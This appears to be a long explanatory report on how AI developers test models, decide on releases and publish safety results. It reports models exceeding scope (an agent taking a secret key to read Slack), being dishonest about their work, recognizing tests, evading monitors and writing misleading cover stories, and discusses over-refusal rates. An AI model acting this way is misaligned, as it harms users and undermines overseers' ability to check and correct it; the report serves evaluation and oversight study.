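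To find out where the forecasts went wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use, but the replay produced different rates, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect it arose mainly because the replay used different software from the live product, a difference OpenAI has since corrected. Without the mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

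The accuracy of the predictions also depends on which conversations the team replays. When it used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even recent conversations may not show how people will use a model with new abilities.

The method also generates only one new response per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. This could hide faults that build up gradually, such as emotional reliance. However, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

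Replaying conversations can reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. For example, an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is only one case, judged in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

### GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own coding tasks

An agent is harder to simulate because it acts on files and online services that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. So when OpenAI replayed its employees' Codex tasks with Astra, it used another model to simulate the responses from Astra's tools. The simulating model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

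OpenAI ran 54,218 tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged actions this serious or worse 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. Assuming the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, but Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

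Some flagged actions were attempts to help that went too far. When an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The flags don't measure whether the work was useful, and a model that attempted less would probably get fewer flags.

OpenAI presents these results as evidence about risk inside the company and warns against treating them as a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose tasks differ. An outside customer might connect the agent to a payroll system, give it vaguer instructions, or have no one who understands what it did. The 0.063% rate therefore can't be applied to customers, and the 53% reduction may not hold for them either.

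The monitor also judged behaviour from the models' written reasoning. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the reduction could be due to the monitor having less evidence.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the cases from traditional evaluations. It seemed to recognize most of the traditional cases by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is in one unprompted, but replayed conversations at least contain few clues that they are tests.

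The coding simulation was less convincing. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the exclusion only covers awareness that the models put into words.

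In Apollo Research's separate tests for deception and sabotage, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

Suppose a model oversteps its instructions on 1% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects half the test tasks, the measured rate will be 0.5%, half the rate that users would experience. Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be with real users, because it may act carelessly when it thinks nothing real is at stake.

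## How do developers decide on a release when the signals disagree?

Test results can conflict even when each test is sound. A candidate model may please users more than the current one but also help more often with harmful requests. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model, fix it first or drop it.

### Four ways to combine the evidence

A developer can multiply each score by a weight, add up the results and pick the model with the highest total. It can set minimum thresholds and refuse to release any model that misses one. It can accept only a Pareto improvement on the model already in use, meaning that at least one measure gets better and none gets worse. Or it can let experts weigh all the evidence and decide against the scores if they see reason to.

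Suppose a developer has three candidates to replace its current model. The figures are invented. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which users prefer the candidate to the current model.

| | User win rate | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 99.4% | 1.2% |
| A | 60% | 96.0% | 0.5% |
| B | 54% | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| C | 52% | 99.6% | 1.5% |

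The developer first gives the win rate a weight of 0.30, the harmless response rate 0.50, and the share of benign requests answered (100% minus the over-refusal rate) 0.20. A's total is

0.30 × 60 + 0.50 × 96.0 + 0.20 × 99.5 = 85.9

B scores 85.6 and C scores 85.1, so A ranks first. If the developer moves 0.05 of the weight from the win rate to the harmless response rate, B ranks first with 87.9, ahead of A at 87.7 and C at 87.5. It would be hard to justify giving the win rate a weight of 0.30 rather than 0.25.

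A weighted sum assumes that enough of one quality can make up for a lack of another. Model A assists with 40 of every 1,000 harmful prompts, five times as many as model B, but it still scores higher under the first weights because users prefer it. That trade-off might be acceptable if the harmful prompts ask for abusive jokes, but not if they ask for help with biological weapons.

Now suppose the developer requires a harmless response rate of at least 99.5% and an over-refusal rate of at most 2%. Only C passes. A threshold rule makes sense only if some failures are unacceptable whatever the model's other merits, and the test can measure them precisely enough. If the test had 1,000 harmful prompts, the limit would be five failures, and C would have had four and B eight. If those are their true rates, then on a fresh set of 1,000 prompts C would fail about one time in five, and B would pass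 about one time in five. Thresholds also miss any fault that nobody has written a test for.

None of the three is a Pareto improvement. A and B give more harmful responses than the current model, and C refuses more benign requests, so under this rule the developer keeps the current model. The rule assumes that the current model is good enough and that no gain is worth any loss. It also becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of tests grows. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on 20 independent measures, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant decline. The new model would be rejected 64% of the time because of at least one false result (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

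Experts might reject all of these answers. A pharmacist reading C's responses could notice that it now buries the four-hour interval between paracetamol doses under several warnings. None of the three numbers measures this fault, but the pharmacist could recommend B because of it. Expert judgment works only if the experts notice such faults and the company listens. OpenAI didn't listen when it launched its April 2025 GPT-4o update despite testers' unease. Letting people overrule the scores also means they can approve a model that scored badly, especially when a launch date is close.

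### What can block a release

In practice, developers set thresholds for the most serious harms and use judgment for most of the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates "additional informational assessments" from the tests OpenAI used to assess whether a model had reached a risk threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

A model that reaches a threshold can still be released, because the threshold determines which safeguards it needs. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and released the model two days after the announcement.

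OpenAI based that decision partly on test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and monitoring. No single score could settle whether these safeguards were enough, but OpenAI judged that together they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

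The alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before OpenAI's staff could use it is closer to a true threshold, since OpenAI calls it "blocking". But OpenAI released Astra despite finding that its written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to attempt sabotage. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

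*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tied dangerous capabilities to safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections. It later took a similar approach with Fable 5, using a wide safety margin. Google's framework allowed the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level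 only after a governance body judged the safety case adequate.

Both frameworks dealt with severe harms, and neither made release depend on a user win rate, a HealthBench score or an over-refusal rate. A company can still hold back a model that users dislike or that refuses too much, but that is a product decision with no published threshold.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, although the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October.

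Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", meaning that it would proceed with a task without asking permission and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

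Jain said in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. The two are hard to separate because an agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks but also have more chances to use a password or service that nobody offered it.

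Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from these press reports. According to them, researchers raised concerns during internal testing and OpenAI then decided against the release, but the reports do not name the person or committee with the final say. The Associated Press called it a delay, while the Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release to work on the safety of future models. The headline of Gangwar's (2026) summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, was much harsher than Jain's own words. Jain gave no scores in these accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed a fixed threshold or OpenAI judged the two declines too large.

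The decision shows a change in what can stop a launch. In May 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. Sixteen months later, deception was one of two stated reasons for shelving a flagship model.

OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the shelving became public. These circumstances may have made the decision easier, but the two regressions were good reasons on their own.

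### What OpenAI released afterwards

On 26 October OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI gives different names to models in the same generation, so the shared version number does not mean that Terra is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, for example, OpenAI offered Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents Terra's tests as an addition to the earlier GPT-6 Astra card. They include tests of whether the model deceives users and whether it respects warnings, which are close to the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

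GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving. The table compares the three Astra models with the models OpenAI measured them against.

| | Better | Worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Resisting jailbreaks, staying within its authorized scope | Easier to monitor through its reasoning: no longer to the same degree | Released after a delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Writing, finishing tasks without help | Honesty about its actions, asking permission | Shelved |
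| GPT-6.2 Astra | Demanding tasks, with less text generated | Reporting known obstacles, resisting jailbreaks, ease of monitoring in some tests | Released after changes to its refusals |

A strict Pareto rule would have stopped all three. OpenAI evidently tolerates some declines, and it can reduce others before release. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well, so it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Such a change can make a model safer, but the model may also refuse more legitimate work in the same areas.

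The decline in reporting obstacles is harder to reconcile with the earlier decision, because GPT-6.1 Astra was also dishonest about its own work. OpenAI may have found the newer fault smaller or less serious, but outsiders can't compare the two without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks these similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and keeping the models aligned to get harder. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which gives his argument some support.

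Some users' opinions also conflicted with benchmark results. The Chinese technology publication 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's overall index with 62 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65. Yet eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found it very unstable and odd. A few prominent users aren't a representative sample, and first impressions can be wrong. But the index averages many tasks, so it could rise even if the model became more erratic or communicated less clearly.

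OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, describes its safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Commercial pressure in both directions

Holding back a model costs money. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

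One developer may pause while a rival continues. Days before OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI later said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has an interest in making that argument, since shared rules would also bind its competitors.

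Customers who tire of waiting can switch to a competing model. On the index that put GPT-6.2 Astra second, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. OpenAI also cut its flagship's API price by 20% with the November release.

There is less direct evidence that refusals and interruptions drive customers away. Fable 5's false positives drew complaints and jokes, and Anthropic presented its later changes as a response to customer feedback. The company clearly thought the friction mattered, but complaints don't show that customers left. OpenAI was willing to accept some friction at first, warning that Astra's launch safeguards would cause more of it than the company ultimately intended.

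Unsafe behaviour can also cause delays, so a developer that skips a month of testing to launch sooner can lose the time it gained. OpenAI's two-week pause followed an incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales in June 2026, when a reported bypass led to export controls.

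In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

These pressures do not reliably balance each other. A delay costs the company money immediately, and its managers can see that cost before they decide. Harm may take months to appear, fall on people outside the company, and be hard to trace to a particular release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can still accept the immediate cost, but one case is not enough to tell how often developers will do so.

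### Staff doubts in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones (an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis), and the sources described them as difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

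Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders only products built with them, such as those for science or mathematics.

Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Mills does not report a case in which executives overruled a failed safety test, and the number of sources doesn't show how widely their colleagues share the fear. The sources also described a technical problem that would affect even well-meaning executives. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model that did this during a release test could meet every threshold and also mislead experts reading the same transcripts.

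OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It cited delays to the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

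Anthropic is right that withholding a model from the public doesn't remove all of the risk. OpenAI's long-running model failed during internal use, and the agents that compromised Hugging Face did so during a test. A rule that applies only at public release would have come too late in both cases. This is a strong argument for setting thresholds that apply before internal use and during training.

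Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

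## Can outsiders compare or check the results?

Outsiders who want to judge a release decision depend mostly on what the developer publishes, and sometimes the developer publishes nothing at first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next year without a model card, Fortune (2025) reported. When a six-page card appeared, an AI governance expert called its safety information "meager", according to Fortune. Google denied that it had broken its commitments. In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also released Grok 4 without a card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI later published a card dated 20 August.

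Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all published cards for their 2026 models. Readers still can't easily compare the results, because each company reports them differently.

### Changes without a starting point

For its everyday safety tests, Google publishes how much each score has changed since the previous model, but not the score itself. The table combines results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and two later cards, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). All figures are percentage-point changes on automated tests.

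| | 3.1 Pro (February), against 3 Pro | 3.7 Flash (August), against 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash (September), against 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety (lower is better) | +0.10 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Multilingual safety (lower is better) | +0.11 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image-to-text safety (lower is better) | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +0.02 | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | −0.08 | +0.84 | +1.1 |

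The largest change is the 5.4-point decline in multilingual safety, which Google DeepMind described as a slight regression. Whether it is slight depends on how often the old model broke the policy. A rise from 30% of test prompts to 35.4% would be fairly small, but a rise from 1% to 6.4% would make violations more than six times as common. Google's staff reviewed flagged responses and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either grader errors or "not egregious". That is reassuring, but Google doesn't say how many responses they reviewed or how many flags were errors.

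Readers can't use changes like these to rank two companies' models, even if both companies use the same test. Suppose company X cuts its violation rate from 12% to 9%, while company Y's rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. X's model would still break the rules about 13 times as often as Y's, but X would look better because the cards would show changes of −3.0 and +0.2 percentage points. Google publishes only the change from the previous model's rate, so readers can't calculate the new model's rate.

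Adding up the changes from several cards is unreliable because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points with Gemini 3.7 Flash and by 1.1 with 3.8 Flash, which suggests a rise of about 1.9 points over two releases. Google described each model as performing similarly to the one before, with low unjustified refusals. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these documents, dates the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within 43 days of one another, so small declines could add up quickly without any single card showing the total.

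It is also hard to find out how Google ran the tests. For its evaluation approach, the 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 card, which refers them to the 3.6 card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the card for 3.5 Flash. Google discloses more about severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes more than 75 pages to them, including sections on independent testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

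### Rates that look alike

Anthropic gives absolute rates with error margins, so readers can see how often a model failed and how precise the estimate is. xAI gives absolute rates without margins. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote requests that showed clear criminal intent, translated them into several languages, and had another model judge whether Grok refused. The fraction Grok 4 answered was 0.00. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 0.07 and 0.05 for two versions of the next model, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a return to 0.00.

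xAI rounds to two decimal places, so the model could have answered some prompts and still had a rate of 0.00. If the test had 3,000 prompts, it could have answered up to 14. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of harmful prompts with the claude.ai system prompt, which xAI's rounding would also turn into 0.00. This wouldn't show that the two models are equally good at refusing, because xAI's prompts make the criminal intent obvious, whereas Anthropic's strict grading counted some answers as failures even when they began with a refusal.

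xAI's own results show how much depends on the test. Grok 4.20 scored 0.00 on the refusal test, but in an automated audit that put it under pressure in more elaborate scenarios, it cooperated with misuse in 14% of chats. On AgentHarm, a public test of malicious tasks for agents, it complied 30% of the time. None of these figures shows whether the model refuses legitimate requests. xAI says it trained Grok not to over-refuse but gives no over-refusal rate, and a model that refused every request would also score 0.00 on the refusal test.

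Even scores for the same model may not be comparable between cards. In an earlier card, xAI gave Grok 4 a score of 0.60 on the questions without images from a virology test. The Grok 4.20 card lists 0.55 for Grok 4 and doesn't specify whether the questions were the same. Both cards give Grok 4 a sycophancy score of 0.07, but the earlier card defines this as the relative change in accuracy when a user suggests a wrong answer, while the later card defines it as the share of answers that change.

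OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, as its two conflicting scores for GPT-5 Instant on emotional reliance showed.

Newer model cards cover more topics. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, has separate refusal tests for child safety, weapons and self-harm. Even with more tests, two companies' results are comparable only if someone gives both models the same prompts and uses the same grader, as Transluce did when it tested several developers' models on mental health.

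### Which model answered the question?

Independent benchmarks give every model the same questions, but in June 2026 the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 made the results hard to interpret. Questions the safeguards flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8 or, in the API, got no answer unless the tester had set up a fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had answered.

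*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes different ways testing companies scored Fable 5 when it refused a task and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score. About 8% of tasks in its index fell back to Opus 4.8, and the blended result put Fable 5 in first place. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

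Counting fallback answers made a large difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with them and 55.56% without them, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only that index would not know how severely the safeguards limited the model for some scientific work.

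The two GPQA scores also show roughly how well Fable 5 did on the questions it was allowed to answer. The safeguards diverted at least 37.6% of the questions, because the 37.6-point gap between the scores is the share that was diverted and that Opus 4.8 then got right. They diverted at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered, so the lower score reflects the filter much more than the model's knowledge of science.

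The safeguards made less difference to the final score on Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a fallback, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. When Opus 4.8 took over, often partway through a task, the pass rate was 17.6%. Including these tasks gave a composite score of 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5, which widened the gap from one percentage point to two.

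Each way of scoring answers a different question:

| What the reader wants to know | Score to use |
|---|---|
| How capable is Fable 5 itself? | Its score on questions it answered, beside other models' scores on the same questions |
| What will someone using Anthropic's apps get? | The blended score |
| What will a company using the API without a fallback get? | The score that counts refusals as failures |

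The capability score is weak evidence of how good the model is at science and security, because most of the questions the filter removed were on those subjects. The other two scores go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers, as it did several times between July and November. An evaluator should therefore publish the test date and the share of fallbacks with the score.

### Testing models against their developers' own rules

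Outsiders can also check whether a model follows the rules its developer has published, which avoids some of the argument about whose standards to apply. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 models from six developers, using 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from rules that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot.

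The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn each statement into prompts. For a rule about being "rationally optimistic", for example, a prompt might involve a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. GPT-4.1 also answered the prompts and rated the results from 1 to 5, and the ratings guided the search for further prompts. The researchers chose 20 prompts per statement with a spread of ratings, 2,360 in all, and checked a small random sample by hand. All the models then answered the prompts, and AI judges decided whether each answer followed the relevant rule.

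The main measure set a deliberately low bar. Each developer's own model judged whether the developer's model followed the developer's rules. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Average scores from three judges, one from each company, were not very different, although self-judging might be expected to raise scores.

These percentages are not a reliable ranking because the companies' rules differ, and a vague rule is easier to satisfy than a precise one. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because the researchers tested Gemini models against rules written for a different chatbot. The prompts may also have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The researchers chose them partly by how GPT-4.1 handled them, so the test includes some on which it did badly, much as a production benchmark overrepresents the failures of older models. Because of this selection, the scores also don't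 estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use.

Results for individual rules are also imprecise. With 20 prompts, a score of 76% has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. A test this small is enough to find a rule that a model breaks most of the time, but not to tell whether a new version follows it slightly better.

The judges' mistakes are harder to deal with than the small samples. One OpenAI rule told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic suggestions and avoid advice that could injure someone if it was wrong. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would prevent the harm, so the judges followed the rule's wording but missed its purpose. All the judges can make that mistake, so averaging their scores doesn't remove it. The rule was partly at fault, and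 audits that find such faults are useful because developers also use written rules to train their models.

Under another rule, refusals should be about one sentence long. GPT-4.1 did well on it, while Claude and Gemini models often gave longer explanations. OpenAI has since trained its models to explain refusals and suggest alternatives, so a newer model could fail the old rule by doing what the company now wants. An audit therefore has to use the rules in force when the model was released. Anthropic has replaced the constitution that SpecEval used, and the tested models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The method is still useful, and OpenAI's Model Spec Evals apply a similar idea to its newer rules. But OpenAI chose the test scenarios itself, so these evals don't replace an outside audit.

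### Should developers publish their tests?

SpecEval released its prompts, the models' answers and the judges' ratings. Developers keep many of their own tests private, often with good reason, because a published question can end up in a model's training data. If a model would normally answer 70% of a test correctly but has memorized the answers to a tenth of the questions, it will score 73%, a gain larger than many of the leads that companies advertise. Leaked safety tests can also mislead, because a model may learn to refuse the published prompts but not reworded versions of them.

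Some prompts are also dangerous or private. Attackers could reuse the prompts in a collection of successful jailbreaks. Production benchmarks come from real conversations, and a message about someone's illness or marriage may identify the writer even after the developer removes the names.

Outside testers also have test questions to keep private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. The foundation would have had to rely on Anthropic's promise not to train on them. As a result, the public got no verified score.

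The argument for disclosure is that readers can't check a developer's judgment if the test is secret. They can't see whether the prompts are realistic, whether the failures are serious, or whether the company has made the test easier since the last release. In the case of the CPR error, a reader who saw only the low score would have concluded that the models were failing to prevent harm, but the judges' explanations showed otherwise. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of several companies' documents, argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk.

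Keeping a test's prompts secret is easier to justify than keeping the rest of the test secret. A developer can keep its current prompts private, publish the harmless ones after replacing them, and let an independent evaluator run the full set. It can also combine public and private questions, as Harvey does for legal work. If a model does much better on the public questions, it was probably trained on them, unless they are easier.

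Many other details could be published at little or no cost to security or privacy:

| Detail | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts for each subject and language | Calculate the margin of error |
| Absolute rates for the new model and the old one | See whether a change is large |
| Instructions for raters and graders, and how often they agree | Judge how strict and how reliable the score is |
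| Which system prompt, classifiers and fallbacks were active | Tell whether the result describes the model or the product |
| Each classifier's miss rate, with the number of harmful requests tested | Check whether fewer false alarms came at the cost of more missed harm |

Sample size matters most when a developer reports no failures. Gray Swan's test used 100 harmful queries, so a result of no failures is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%. With 3,000 queries, that limit would have been about 0.1%.

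Publishing some of these details could be risky. Instructions for grading answers about biological weapons could reveal which technical steps the experts consider most important, so a developer might withhold them. An attacker would learn very little from an overall miss rate for cybersecurity, but could use a breakdown by jailbreak technique to choose which one to try. These exceptions don't justify withholding the instructions for ordinary health questions. OpenAI could explain whether "ask a doctor" counts as a good answer about paracetamol without publishing anyone's conversation.

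Developers could also be clearer about how they use feedback from their products. The *Google Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford research centre that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gave Google zero on revealing which usage data it trains on. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company is measuring success with the same user signals it trained on. Google's safety table would be easier to fix, by adding a column with the previous model's rates.
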